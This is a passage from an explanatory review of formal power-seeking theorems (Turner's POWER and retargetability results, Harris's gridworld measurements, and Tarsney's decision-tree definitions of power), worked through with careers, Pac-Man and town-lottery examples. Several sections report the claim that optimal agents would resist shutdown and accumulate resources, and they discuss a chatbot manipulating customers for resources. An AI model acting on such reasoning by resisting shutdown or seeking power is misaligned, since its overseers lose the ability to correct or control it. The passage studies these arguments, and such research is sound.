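This does not change the two POWER values, because in the limit the reward from one passing step is negligible compared with the reward from staying in a final state forever. It does change the optimality probabilities. Many agents can reach their favorite final state by either route, so small differences along the way decide which route is best.

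If trade school had a random reward of its own, a very patient student who wanted to be a teacher should go there first whenever a year at trade school was more rewarding than a year of teaching. Trade school's reward would be higher than those of all three careers a quarter of the time. So a quarter of the two-thirds of students who prefer a college career, or 1/6 of all students, would go to trade school first. Together with the 1/3 who want to be electricians, that makes half of all students, so the two schools would be optimal equally often.

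The appendix's probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 are therefore wrong if the states the agent passes through have random rewards, but correct if only final states have rewards. With that change, the counterexample shows, as the paper claims, that seeking more POWER doesn't guarantee that an action is optimal for more goals.

### Why the old intuition is usually right

Turner conceded that the intuition behind the fixed-drive view is usually true, and he still thought Tic-Tac-Toe provided a strong conceptual argument that agents tend to seek power. A move that ends the game leaves the player with one final board, while a move that continues it may leave several. If the player is patient enough and each final board is equally likely to be the best, continuing the game will usually be optimal for more reward functions than ending it.

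Tic-Tac-Toe also lacks the delay that causes the trouble in the career example. A given final board has a fixed number of marks, so every route to it takes the same number of moves. Keeping the game going therefore never delays an outcome the player could have reached sooner.

POWER and optimality probability can also differ only to a limited extent in examples like the student's. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the schools themselves give no reward, no student can gain more than 1 by being at trade school instead of college. If trade school's POWER were 0.3 higher than college's, trade school would have to be the better choice for at least 30 percent of reward functions. A large advantage in POWER therefore means that a substantial share of agents, though not necessarily a majority, will choose the option with more POWER.

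When an option has only slightly more POWER than another, choosing it may be optimal for only a tiny share of reward functions. Suppose college led to 99 careers instead of two, and trade school still led either to one other career or to college. For a sufficiently patient student, trade school would have more POWER by about 0.0001, but going there first would be optimal for only 1 percent of reward functions.

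In a comment on TurnTrout's post, Kosoy suggested another reason to expect agents to seek power. If a state has paths to most other states, closing a few paths will probably leave other routes. She proposed, without proof, that this would hold for most maps drawn at random from some reasonable distribution. If so, when an agent's map might be wrong or its circumstances might change, gaining power would be a safer plan than heading directly for a goal.

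Her point can reverse the result for the student. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that college will stop training both accountants and teachers, and students find out only after a year at whichever school they chose. Those at college would then have no career, while those at trade school could still become electricians. At γ = 0.9, starting at trade school is now optimal for any student who values being an electrician at more than 40 percent of their favorite college career. That is 73 percent of reward functions, up from 33 percent when the student knew for certain which careers each school led to.

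Real agents rarely know their environment perfectly, so this is a good reason to expect power-seeking more often than the original example suggests. It still applies only to students who can choose trade school, since those who start at college face the same risk but cannot go back.

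## What the power-seeking theorems require of the starting state

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) rules out detours like the one through trade school by placing conditions on what the agent can do from a particular state. Each of its main theorems compares two actions available at a state *s*, or two sets of outcomes reachable from *s*. If the agent starts in a different state, the comparison must be redone with the options available there.

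### Counting goals by swapping rewards

Turner's 2019 results assumed that every state's reward comes from the same distribution. The 2021 theorems don't need that assumption. They apply to the *orbit* of any reward function, which is the set of all reward functions made by rearranging its values among the states.

"Most reward functions" then has an exact meaning. Let f and g be two quantities that depend on the reward function R, such as how well an agent can do after each of two actions. Then

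f ≥most g

means that in every orbit, the rearrangements with f > g are at least as numerous as those with f < g.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the idea with a simplified version of Pac-Man, a video game in which the player moves through a maze and dies on touching a ghost. Here the player can go left and die, or go right and finish with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is best in two of the six arrangements, and swapping rewards turns each of those into two arrangements where survival is best:

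| Death is best | Swap ghost and cherry | Swap ghost and apple |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost 10, cherry 5, apple 0 | Ghost 5, cherry 10, apple 0 | Ghost 0, cherry 5, apple 10 |
| Ghost 10, cherry 0, apple 5 | Ghost 0, cherry 10, apple 5 | Ghost 5, cherry 0, apple 10 |

The six entries are all different, so survival is better in four arrangements and worse in two. These counts are the same for any three different numbers, as they were for the very patient household robot.

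The result therefore depends on giving every rearrangement equal weight, but not on an observer's guess about how large rewards tend to be. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

Having more options does not guarantee that an action is optimal under most assignments of rewards to outcomes. Suppose going left leads to outcome 1 for certain, while going right offers a choice of two gambles. One gives a 70 percent chance of outcome 2 and a 30 percent chance of outcome 3, and the other reverses those chances. If the rewards 10, 9 and 0 are assigned to the three outcomes, going left is optimal whenever outcome 1 gets the 10 or the 9, because the better gamble is then worth at most 7. Left is therefore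 optimal in four of the six possible assignments, even though going right offers twice as many options.

For this reason, the theorems require the larger set of options to *contain a copy* of the smaller one. This means some swap of state labels turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger set. In the Pac-Man example, swapping "ghost" and "cherry" does this. No relabeling can turn a certain outcome into a gamble, so the theorems don't apply to the choice between left and right in the gambling example.

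### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions at *s*, called *a* and *a′*. Each action leaves the agent with a set of possible futures, described by how much discounted time it would spend in each state. Suppose the futures available after *a* contain a copy of those available after *a′*. Then two results hold at every discount rate:

- average POWER after *a* ≥most average POWER after *a′*, provided that the agent cannot return to *s* after taking *a′*
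- P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ), where P is optimality probability, provided that no other action at *s* leads to any of the states that *a* and *a′* lead to

The household robot at Dock meets all these conditions. Switching off leaves it with one future, staying in Off forever, while going to Hall leaves it with two, staying in Hall or continuing to Garden. Swapping the labels of Off and Hall turns "Off forever" into "Hall forever", so the futures through Hall include a copy of the future through Off, plus the one that continues to Garden. The robot can't return to Dock from Off, and no third action leads anywhere. Going to Hall is therefore optimal for most reward functions at every discount rate.

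This agrees with the optimality probability of 1/2 + γ/6 under uniform rewards. The proposition extends the result to any distribution in which the states' rewards are independent and identically distributed. Rearranging the states doesn't change such a distribution, so its orbit has only one member, and going to Hall must be optimal at least as often as switching off.

The proposition doesn't apply to the student at the fork, because trade school leads to only one career as quickly as college leads to two.

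Turner and colleagues also describe a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. They suggest that breaking the vase immediately is a mistake for most reward functions, because the robot would permanently lose some of its options. If the vase is already broken when the robot enters, the robot doesn't have this reason to be careful.

The condition about returning to *s* excludes a case where POWER would be misleading. Suppose a robot is in a waiting room with a one-way door. It can stay as long as it likes, or go through the door into a corridor and then settle permanently in one of four other rooms. With uniform rewards and a very patient robot, the waiting room has a POWER of 5/6, the average of the largest of five draws, and the corridor has a POWER of 4/5. Staying keeps more POWER, but the waiting room is the best place to settle for only one reward function in five, so the robot should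 leave immediately under the other four-fifths.

### Where patient agents end up

Because Proposition 6.9 covers every discount rate, it requires the copied futures to match at every step. Turner's 2020 post *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* explains how the requirements change with the discount rate, γ. If rewards are independent and identically distributed and the environment is deterministic, an agent with γ = 0 shows no instrumental convergence, since every state it could enter next is equally likely to have the highest reward. When γ is between 0 and 1, an action that leads to strictly more options is more likely to be optimal. If an agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, only the places where it could end up matter, so the routes to them no longer have to match.

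Theorem 6.13 concerns agents of this last kind. It uses recurrent state distributions (RSDs), Turner and colleagues' term for the share of time an agent spends in each state in the long run. A robot that settles in Garden spends all its time there, while one that alternates between two rooms forever spends half its time in each. RSD(*s*) is the set of all RSDs the agent can bring about from *s*.

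Let D and D′ be two sets of patterns from RSD(*s*). Suppose D contains a copy of D′, and any other pattern that could be uniquely best shares no states with the patterns in D or D′. Then

P(D, average) ≥most P(D′, average)

where P(D, average) is the share of reward functions for which some pattern in D gives the highest possible average reward. The starting state matters because both sets have to be within reach of it.

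Corollary 6.14 is simpler to apply. Suppose an agent at *s* could settle permanently in state *x*, but could also settle permanently in at least one other state. Then

P(RSD(s) without x, average) ≥most P(x, average)

In other words, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere other than *x*. If there are at least three states where the agent could settle, the reverse inequality fails. With uniform rewards, the household robot's prospects are as follows:

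| Starting state | Where it could settle | Best place to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | Off, Hall or Garden | Each for one-third of reward functions |
| Hall | Hall or Garden | Each for half |
| Garden | Garden | Garden for all |
| Off | Off | Off for all |

At Dock, the corollary applies to Garden as much as to Off, since two-thirds of robots should end up outside Garden too. Shutdown is different only because one action at Dock leads to Off alone, while the other keeps both remaining places within reach.

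The corollary covers only where agents settle. A robot that could idle in the center of a room will usually have somewhere better to stay, but it may still cross the center to get there. Avoiding shutdown as a final outcome, however, requires never entering it, because shutdown is a terminal state.

Turner and colleagues suggest applying the theorem to what they call a fork in the road, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. The action that leads to the larger set is average-optimal for most reward functions and leads to more POWER for most of them. The two measures disagreed in the career example, where the schools don't form such a fork because accounting and teaching can be reached from both. Turner and colleagues think that forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions.

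Turner and colleagues use the example of a Pac-Man position with a ghost immediately to the player's left. Touching the ghost ends the game, and the screen permanently shows the final configuration. They keep the rules of the game but replace its scoring with other reward functions. Going left leads to a single game-over screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of long-run outcomes, so for most reward functions it is average-optimal to go right rather than left.

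The player may avoid this ghost in order to end the game in a different configuration rather than to live forever, since many of those later outcomes are also game-over screens. The result also depends on the player's position. In an empty corridor where both directions lead to the same endings, the corollary gives no reason to prefer either.

Theorem 6.13 and its corollary hold exactly only for agents that care about average reward. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER in the limit also leads to more POWER for sufficiently patient agents. They leave the corresponding result about optimality to future work. They conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

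### When the starting state hardly matters

Some starting states are almost interchangeable. Suppose that *s* and *s′* can each reach the other in one step for certain, and that all rewards lie between *b* and *c*. Proposition 5.5 gives the bound

|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ)

An agent at *s* can move to *s′* and then do anything that an agent already there could do, with only one step's delay. A single step makes up at most 1 − γ of the agent's total discounted future, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states can differ by at most 0.5 at γ = 0.5 and by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

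If two states are *k* steps apart along a path the agent can follow in either direction, their POWER can differ by at most *k*(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the bound for states 100 steps apart is 1, which rules out nothing. A larger map therefore requires a more patient agent for the bound to be informative across it.

An agent that cares only about average reward does equally well in the long run from any starting state in a region where it can get from any state to any other, though its first move still depends on where it starts. This result is the paper's strongest formal support for the fixed-drive view, since a patient agent in such a region can make up for a bad start. But it also weakens the case for hurrying to gain power, because no move within the region does a patient agent much harm.

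When a move is irreversible, the difference in POWER between the two states can persist however patient the agent becomes. The household robot has clearly more POWER at Dock than at Off, because it can go from Dock to Off but can't come back.

Shutdown is the irreversible move that matters most for AI safety. Turner and colleagues write that average-optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". Whether it is physically possible depends on the starting state. If the operators have already cut the power, or if the agent has no action that would prevent them from doing so, every available future ends in shutdown and the corollary gives no reason to expect resistance. An agent with the same goals could have a strong reason to resist an hour earlier, when it could still prevent the shutdown.

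### Measuring POWER in mazes

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, measured how POWER varies across gridworlds, small maps made of square cells. At each step, the agent can move to a neighboring cell or stay where it is. Harris drew each cell's reward independently from the numbers between 0 and 1 and calculated optimal policies for many such reward functions.

In a three-by-three grid, the center has the most POWER and the corners have the least. For a very impatient agent, POWER depends on how many cells it could occupy next. It could occupy three from a corner, including the corner itself, and five from the center, so POWER is 3/4 in the corner and 5/6 in the center. An extremely patient agent can easily reach all nine cells from anywhere, so POWER approaches 9/10 everywhere.

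Harris found a similar pattern in a larger maze at γ = 0.01. POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. Junctions had roughly equal POWER wherever they were, because rewards beyond the next step counted for almost nothing. At γ = 0.99, a junction's position in the whole maze mattered more. Harris compared two junctions with the same number of immediate moves, and the one from which every cell was within 7 steps had more POWER at this discount rate than the one whose farthest cell was at least 10 steps away.

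Harris concluded that as agents become more patient, instrumental value concentrates in fewer, more central states. This is compatible with Proposition 5.5, which implies that neighboring cells become more alike, because Harris was comparing cells for an agent with a given discount rate. The colors in his animation run from the lowest POWER to the highest in each frame, so a central cell can stand out clearly even if its advantage is tiny. The maze results show where a patient agent would have the most POWER, but not that it would lose much by starting elsewhere.

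Harris also studied two agents sharing a maze. One far-sighted agent valued being able to trap the other in a dead-end corridor by standing at its entrance. Standing there would also limit its own movements, and in that case it preferred to keep its options open. The value of a cell therefore depended on where the other agent was, which is also part of the starting state. More generally, agents with unrelated final goals tended to compete over instrumental ones.

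Asked by a reader about a machine that wants only paperclips, Harris suggested that it would first accumulate POWER and then spend it. Machines that want paperclips, thumbtacks or pencils might all begin by turning Earth into computers, but would then use them differently. He proposed testing this by plotting an agent's POWER as it moves through a maze, to see whether POWER rises as the agent approaches a junction and falls as it approaches the final goal. If he is right, an agent that starts with plenty of power may spend it immediately and show very little power-seeking.

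### Who decides what counts as a state

All these counts depend on how the modeler divides the world into states. In the three-outcome Pac-Man, death counts as one outcome and fruit as two. If the modeler distinguished three ways of dying, perhaps by which way the ghost was facing, death would be best in three-fifths of arrangements. Turner addressed this problem in *MDPs are not subjective*, where he asked why the game-over state couldn't be 5 googolplex different terminal states. Going left would then be best in almost all arrangements.

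Turner's answer was that a real agent's architecture and environment fix the MDP, so nobody is free to model the agent however they like. The architecture determines which observations the agent can tell apart and which actions it can take, and the environment determines what those actions lead to. No machine that people could build would be able to distinguish that many deaths.

Adam Shimi, another researcher, replied that this only moves the choice to the agent's interface. A designer could give Pac-Man just three states: the start, death by ghost, and survival. All the ways of surviving would then count as one outcome, and going right would no longer count as seeking more power than going left. Shimi didn't think the choice was arbitrary, though, because designers want models simple enough to use but detailed enough for the agent to perform well. He expected most models that balance the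 two to give similar results.

Turner agreed that the interface doesn't have to be unique. He wanted to predict what the agents people build will do, which requires estimating which interfaces people will choose. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it appears. A system's states are partly a design decision until someone builds it, and after that they are a fact about the system. Either way, a claim about the starting state is incomplete without a description of what the agent can distinguish.

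Another reader offered a harder example, a sales chatbot whose state is the full text of the conversation so far. Every message it could send leads to a new state, and every state has the same number of possible continuations. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, all states have equal POWER. Turner agreed and said such a model has no convergent instrumental goals.

The reader objected that a sufficiently capable chatbot might manipulate the customer and gain control of resources. Turner replied that instrumental convergence seems to hold reliably across many environments and goals, but was never supposed to hold in every situation involving capable AI. Anyone who applies it has to explain why it holds in the environment at hand. If the customer can shut the chatbot down, or if the chatbot's messages can get it access to more computers, the model has to include those possibilities,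 and POWER will change.

The reader then pointed out that adding a complete log of the agent's actions to the state would make any environment resemble the chatbot's. If a log continued to record Pac-Man's key presses after his death, there would be as many distinguishable futures after death as after survival, and the tendency to avoid the ghost would disappear.

Turner accepted this too, but only for arbitrary goals about the expanded set of states, including goals that reward arbitrary sequences of key presses. People are much more likely to give an agent goals about things like fruit or money, and most such goals still favor staying alive. This defense is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that the theorems hold without any assumptions about goals. The choice of what counts as a state also determines which goals are counted.

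### Agents that don't choose the best option

The 2021 theorems assume optimal agents, but the swapping argument works under a much weaker assumption. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure *retargetable* from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some rearrangement turns every parameter setting that favors A into one that favors B. The parameter can be a utility function or anything else that affects the agent's choice. If *n* different rearrangements do this and no two of them ever produce the same setting, the settings that favor B outnumber those that favor A by at least *n* to 1 in every orbit.

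The three-outcome Pac-Man shows how broad this is. The table counts the six ways of assigning 10, 5 and 0 to the ghost, cherry and apple:

| How the agent chooses | Death more likely | Survival more likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best outcome | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Takes the worst outcome | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Picks any outcome at random | 0 | 6 | 0 |
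| Always goes to the ghost | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Even an agent that tries to get the worst outcome usually survives, because the worst outcome is more often a fruit than the ghost. An agent that always goes to the ghost is the exception, since changing the rewards doesn't affect its behavior.

Picking an outcome at random is different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a randomly chosen destination and the second to turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man player who presses random keys will probably die early, but one who picks a random ending and knows how to reach it will usually have to survive for a while first.

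It also matters whether an agent is rewarded for its moves or for where it ends up. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game that starts the player on a platform at the top of a ladder. The player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose that every first move except going down is fatal. An agent rewarded only for its first move will choose a fatal one in four-fifths of the ways to arrange the rewards among the moves, because four of the five moves are fatal. An agent rewarded for where it ends up will usually go down and survive. The two agents tend to do opposite things, even though they start in the same state and are equally good at getting what they want.

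Turner and Tadepalli then consider which screen the player sees after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because the player can visit other rooms and collect different combinations of items. An agent that can reach any of these screens will therefore leave the first room for most reward functions. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the room under any of the reward functions they consider, so changing the rewards can't retarget it to outcomes elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, which explores much better, to be far more retargetable from the same starting position.

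"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" similarly argues that the reinforcement learning agents of 2022 posed little danger because they couldn't learn the complicated actions needed to resist shutdown, even though resisting would have helped with many goals. It predicts that better training methods will remove this limitation. The argument doesn't apply to an AI system whose behavior is insensitive to its goals, and it gives less reason to worry about one that cares about its immediate actions instead of their results. The paper also leaves open how to apply its main theorem to environments with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe.

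### Whether reward functions describe what trained agents want

In his thesis, Turner (2022) concluded that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction after deployment, because most goals conflict with human ones. This inference treats the reward function as the agent's goal. By then, Turner had begun to doubt that this describes trained neural networks well. A training algorithm uses rewards to adjust the network, but the network may not learn to pursue reward. Turner and Tadepalli mention the problem in a footnote and say they use the term "reward function" somewhat loosely.

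Turner later said that the 2021 paper makes this mistake very strongly and the 2022 paper less so. He also came to see the focus on optimal policies as misleading. Years earlier, a critic had told him that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complicated, and that studying it would reveal little about how a skilled but limited agent behaves. At the time, Turner defended optimal policies as a useful simplification, like a physicist's frictionless surface. He later wrote that the critic had been right and that ignoring the advice had made his work much less useful.

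He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that choose plans based on an internal goal, such as producing more diamonds. But to apply them to a trained network of this kind, researchers would need to count the goals training might give it and the outcomes it can represent when it makes a choice. Both are harder to list than the rooms a household robot can reach from its dock.

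## Ranking situations by power without regard to the path

While Turner's theorems compare the actions available in a given state, Tarsney asks whether some situations are better than others for agents with almost any goals, regardless of how the agents reached them.

He avoids MDPs for two reasons. The 2021 theorems of Turner and colleagues, which he names as the closest precedent for his own, assume that the agent maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, and he considers this a fairly specific assumption about final goals. Other theorems, such as those of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, assume a lot about the environment.

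### Decision trees and the lotteries they offer

Tarsney uses decision trees instead. A decision tree has choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch, and chance nodes, where each branch has a fixed probability. Every path ends in a final outcome, and only final outcomes have utility.

Suppose a town will draw a ticket from a drum to decide whether an empty lot becomes a park, a school or a market. The drum holds one ticket for each use. A resident first decides whether to take a seat on the planning committee. If she takes it, she adds one ticket for whichever use she chooses. Her two decisions are choice nodes, and the draw is a chance node.

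A strategy assigns each choice node either an action or a set of probabilities for choosing among the actions. If the resident takes the seat and adds a ticket for the park, the park has a probability of 1/2 and the other uses have 1/4 each. Tarsney calls a set of outcome probabilities like this a lottery.

A subtree is the part of the tree that begins at a given node. It gives the agent a set of lotteries, one for each strategy she could follow from there. Off the committee, the resident has only one lottery, which gives each use a probability of 1/3. On the committee, she can choose among three lotteries, each favoring a different use, or get any mixture of them by choosing her ticket at random.

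Tarsney assumes that agents maximize expected utility, so an agent values a subtree by the best lottery it offers. Each agent therefore has a fixed ranking of subtrees that doesn't depend on what other branches are available, the rest of the tree or her past choices. Where she starts determines which subtrees she can choose between, but not how she ranks them. For example, students in the town with only a trade school all attend it, though two-thirds of them would choose college if they could.

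This works only if the outcomes include everything the agent cares about. If the resident hates meetings, then "a park, after a year of meetings" is a different outcome from "a park". Tarsney also acknowledges that it is a substantive assumption that agents maximize expected utility, and he is skeptical of the argument that any sufficiently optimized agent will do so.

### Weak, strict and absolute convergence

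Like Turner, Tarsney represents the agent's goals as a utility function drawn at random. He treats all outcomes alike, rules nothing out, and assumes there is no chance that the agent values every outcome equally, since such an agent would in effect have no goals. He does not assume that utilities are independent or uniformly distributed. An agent with a utility function drawn this way is a "random agent", and it breaks ties at random.

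He then defines three grades of convergence. Suppose a random agent has to choose between two subtrees, one of which has more power according to some definition of power. That kind of power is

- weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the subtree with more of it,
- strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose that subtree, and
- absolutely convergent if the agent chooses that subtree with probability 1.

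Each claim has to hold for every distribution of utility functions that meets the three conditions.

These definitions cover only choices between two subtrees, and adding more options can change the prediction. Suppose one branch lets the agent pick either of two outcomes, while each of 98 other branches leads to a single outcome. If no outcomes tie, two-thirds of random agents would prefer the first branch to any one of the others. But when all 99 branches are available, only 2 percent choose it, because the agent's favorite outcome is usually in another branch. The starting situation therefore affects how often agents choose the more powerful option, even when their rankings of the outcomes stay the same.

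### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney understands power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries. He offers four definitions of what makes one range wider than another:

| Definition | Subtree A has more power than subtree B if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | B's lotteries all lie inside A's set, away from its edge | Absolute |
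| Permuted inclusion | A includes B's lotteries, and more, once the outcomes in B are relabeled | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | B's lotteries lie inside A's set, away from its edge, once the outcomes in B are relabeled | Strict |

The town's drum illustrates all four. For inclusion, suppose the resident could become a park sponsor, who may add one ticket for the park or leave the drum alone. A sponsor can choose the same lottery that any other resident has, plus some new ones. Adding a ticket benefits residents who value the park more than the average of the school and the market. The others leave the drum alone and lose nothing. Some residents therefore strictly prefer to be sponsors and nobody strictly prefers not to be, so a random resident becomes a sponsor more than half the time. If utilities are independent and uniform, the share is three-quarters.

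Tarsney's general proof has the same structure. If A offers a lottery that B doesn't, some utility function ranks that lottery above everything in B. Slightly different utility functions do too, so a random agent has a positive probability of having one of them. All other agents can do at least as well in A as in B.

A triangle can illustrate interiority. Each corner is one of the three uses, and each point is a lottery over them. A resident who is off the committee is stuck at the center. A committee member can reach any point in a smaller triangle around the center, so she can move in every direction. Unless she is indifferent among all three uses, she can shift some probability from a use she likes less to one she likes more. Every resident who isn't indifferent therefore strictly prefers to be on the committee, and would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get there. Tarsney suggests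 that money, energy and computing power might improve an agent's position in a similar way.

Both definitions are very demanding, because most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so one set of lotteries rarely includes all of another. Gallow had also warned that some ways of defining power make it useful by definition. Tarsney concedes that his first two results are elementary, but compares them to theorems about infinitely repeated games, which are informative even though no real game goes on forever.

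The other two definitions apply more widely because they ignore which particular outcomes an agent can influence. Suppose the resident must choose between two drums, each with six tickets:

- The north drum has three tickets for the park, two for the school and one for the market, and she cannot change it.
- The south drum has two for the park, three for the school and one for the market, and she may replace one park ticket with a school ticket.

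Swapping the labels "park" and "school" turns the north drum's lottery into one that the south drum offers. The south drum offers other lotteries too, so it has more power by permuted inclusion. But residents choose the north drum if they prefer the park and the south drum if they prefer the school. The extra choice helps only residents who would have chosen the south drum anyway, so a random resident is equally likely to choose either drum. This is Tarsney's counterexample with tickets in place of probabilities, and it shows why permuted inclusion is not strictly convergent. It is still weakly convergent, because a random agent is as likely to prefer a set of lotteries as a relabeled copy of it, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it worse.

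Permuted interiority requires the extra options to be useful to more kinds of agents. Suppose the two drums have ten tickets each:

- The east drum has six for the park, two for the school and two for the market, and the resident cannot change it.
- The west drum has two for the park, six for the school and two for the market, and she may replace any one ticket with a ticket for another use.

Everyone who prefers the school to the park chooses the west drum. So do some residents who slightly prefer the park, such as those who dislike the market so strongly that replacing a market ticket is worth more to them than the east drum's extra park tickets. With independent and uniform utilities, 7 out of 12 residents choose the west drum. Tarsney's proof relies on a similar group of agents, who slightly prefer B to its relabeled copy but prefer A to both. The two sides would otherwise be evenly matched,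 so this group makes A the more likely choice.

### How survival and information fit

Tarsney argues that inclusion and interiority support several of the usual examples of convergent goals. An agent that no longer exists can't affect anything, so only one lottery is available to it. If it had survived, it could have brought about roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Survival therefore offers at least as much power by inclusion. It usually offers more by interiority, except when the lottery that follows the agent's death is on the edge of the set it could bring about alive.

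This argument assumes that doing nothing has the same results as being dead. That might be false if the agent uses electricity that its goal requires elsewhere, or if being switched off is one of the outcomes it cares about. For example, the household robot can settle in two places from Hall, neither of which is Off. Hall therefore has more power than Off by permuted inclusion, but plain inclusion doesn't rank them.

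Acquiring information works similarly. Suppose a traveler can take either of two roads to an airport and knows that one is closed, but not which. Whichever she picks, she has a 1/2 chance of arriving. If she checks a traffic report first, she can be certain of arriving. She could also ignore the report and keep her 1/2 chance, so checking leaves her no worse off.

Tarsney applies the same reasoning to improvements in thinking that let an agent learn more from the evidence it already has. The argument is closely related to I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximizes it. But getting information often takes time or money, and the argument also depends on the agent being certain that it will respond rationally to what it learns.

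Tarsney acknowledges that the case for resources is weaker. It requires the idealized assumption that money or energy makes an agent better at achieving any goal.

### Two positions that nobody can rank in advance

None of the four definitions ranks every pair of subtrees, and Tarsney proves that no better definition could. Suppose the drum again holds one ticket for each use and the resident can take one of two jobs. The inspector may remove any one ticket, which leaves the other two uses with a probability of 1/2 each. The promoter may add two tickets for any one use, which raises its probability to 3/5 and leaves the others with 1/5 each. The better job depends on the resident's goals:

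| Resident's goals | Expected utility as inspector | Expected utility as promoter |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one use: values of 1, 1 and 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Likes only one use: values of 1, 0 and 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

If the best use is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0, being the inspector is better whenever the middle use is worth more than 1/3. If utilities are independent and uniform, this is true for two-thirds of residents.

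But Tarsney doesn't assume uniform utilities. Nearly every resident might like only one use. That distribution meets his three conditions as long as each use is equally likely to be the one a resident likes, and every other pattern of preferences has at least a tiny chance. A random resident would then almost certainly choose to be the promoter. If nearly every resident disliked only one use, a random resident would almost certainly choose to be the inspector. A complete ranking has to put one job at least as high as the other, so its prediction would be wrong for one of these distributions. This is Tarsney's Proposition 5, and a similar construction works for any larger number of outcomes.

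He considers one natural way to measure power with a single number, which is to find the highest probability the agent can give each set of outcomes and average these probabilities. This measure gives the inspector about 0.69 and the promoter 0.65, if the average includes the empty set and the set of all three uses. The inspector has more power by this measure, but residents who like only one use would still rather be the promoter.

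Tarsney's explanation is that different agents want different kinds of power. An agent that is happy with most outcomes mainly wants protection from the few it dislikes, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of getting one of the few it likes.

The state-relative view has this problem too. An observer who knows the resident's starting state, her two options and all the probabilities still can't predict which job she is more likely to choose. Turner's POWER can rank the two jobs only because calculating it requires choosing a distribution of goals first.

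### Whether a late career is a different outcome

Tarsney's results are consistent with the career example in TurnTrout's post, where only a third of students should go to trade school first, even though it leaves three careers open and college leaves two. The two seem to conflict because they treat a career that begins a year late differently.

In Tarsney's framework, someone has to decide whether "teacher" and "teacher, a year late" are the same outcome. If they are different, the student faces five outcomes. Trade school leads to electrician, late accountant and late teacher, while college leads to accountant and teacher on time. If there are no ties, a random agent is equally likely to favor any of the five, so going to trade school first is best for 3/5 of such agents.

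In the original example, however, a late college career can never be the student's favorite, because the same career on time is always slightly better. Treating lateness in different ways gives three different answers:

| Value of a college career that begins a year late | Share of agents that choose trade school first |
|---|---|
| The same as on time | 2/3, with ties broken at random |
| Slightly less than on time | 1/3 |
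| Unrelated to its value on time | 3/5 |

In the first row, trade school has more power by inclusion, and in the last it has more by permuted inclusion. The middle row violates the assumption that every rearrangement of utilities is equally likely. If a student assigns utility 0.9 to starting teaching on time and 0.8 to starting a year late, swapping the two numbers produces a student who would rather start late, and the original example has no such students. Tarsney's theorems therefore don't apply to that row, and his results are consistent with Turner's.

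Tarsney and Turner disagree about what it means to know nothing about an agent's goals. On Tarsney's approach, an observer who treats starting a career later as a separate outcome from starting it now has to allow for a student who loves teaching if she starts this year and hates it if she starts next year. Turner's discounting rules that student out, so it relies on the kind of assumption about final goals that Tarsney wanted to avoid.

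For a delay of one year, Turner's assumption seems more realistic. If some students treat late careers as unrelated outcomes and the rest mind the delay only slightly, most students should go to trade school first only if those who treat late careers as unrelated make up more than 5/8 of the total. But a rescue that arrives a day late may be worth nothing, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a slightly worse version of a rescue on time.

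Thorstad raises a similar problem for the 2021 theorems with a case he calls Dreamland. He replaces an agent's single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions. Thorstad says defenders of the theorems could accept this, but then designers could solve the problem of shutdown avoidance by telling agents about Dreamland. Defenders could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much alike. Thorstad is sympathetic to that reply, but thinks it gives up the counting argument used to predict shutdown avoidance.

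Late careers and sheep-counting states cause the same problem as extra ways for Pac-Man to die, because each near-duplicate counts as a separate outcome. The problem affects Tarsney's two permuted definitions, which depend on relabeling outcomes. It doesn't affect inclusion or interiority in the same way, because their proofs don't assume that all rearrangements are equally likely. If situation A offers everything that situation B offers, no agent can do better in B, even if many outcomes are nearly identical.

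An agent might also dislike seeking power in itself, regardless of the results. Tarsney thinks this possibility would rule out absolute convergence, because the dislike could be arbitrarily strong. He suggests that weak and strict convergence might still hold, because an observer who knows nothing about the agent has no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to enjoy it. The observer would have such a reason if they knew that the agent was an AI system whose developers had trained it to avoid seizing control. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

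### Absolute power and a world of rivals

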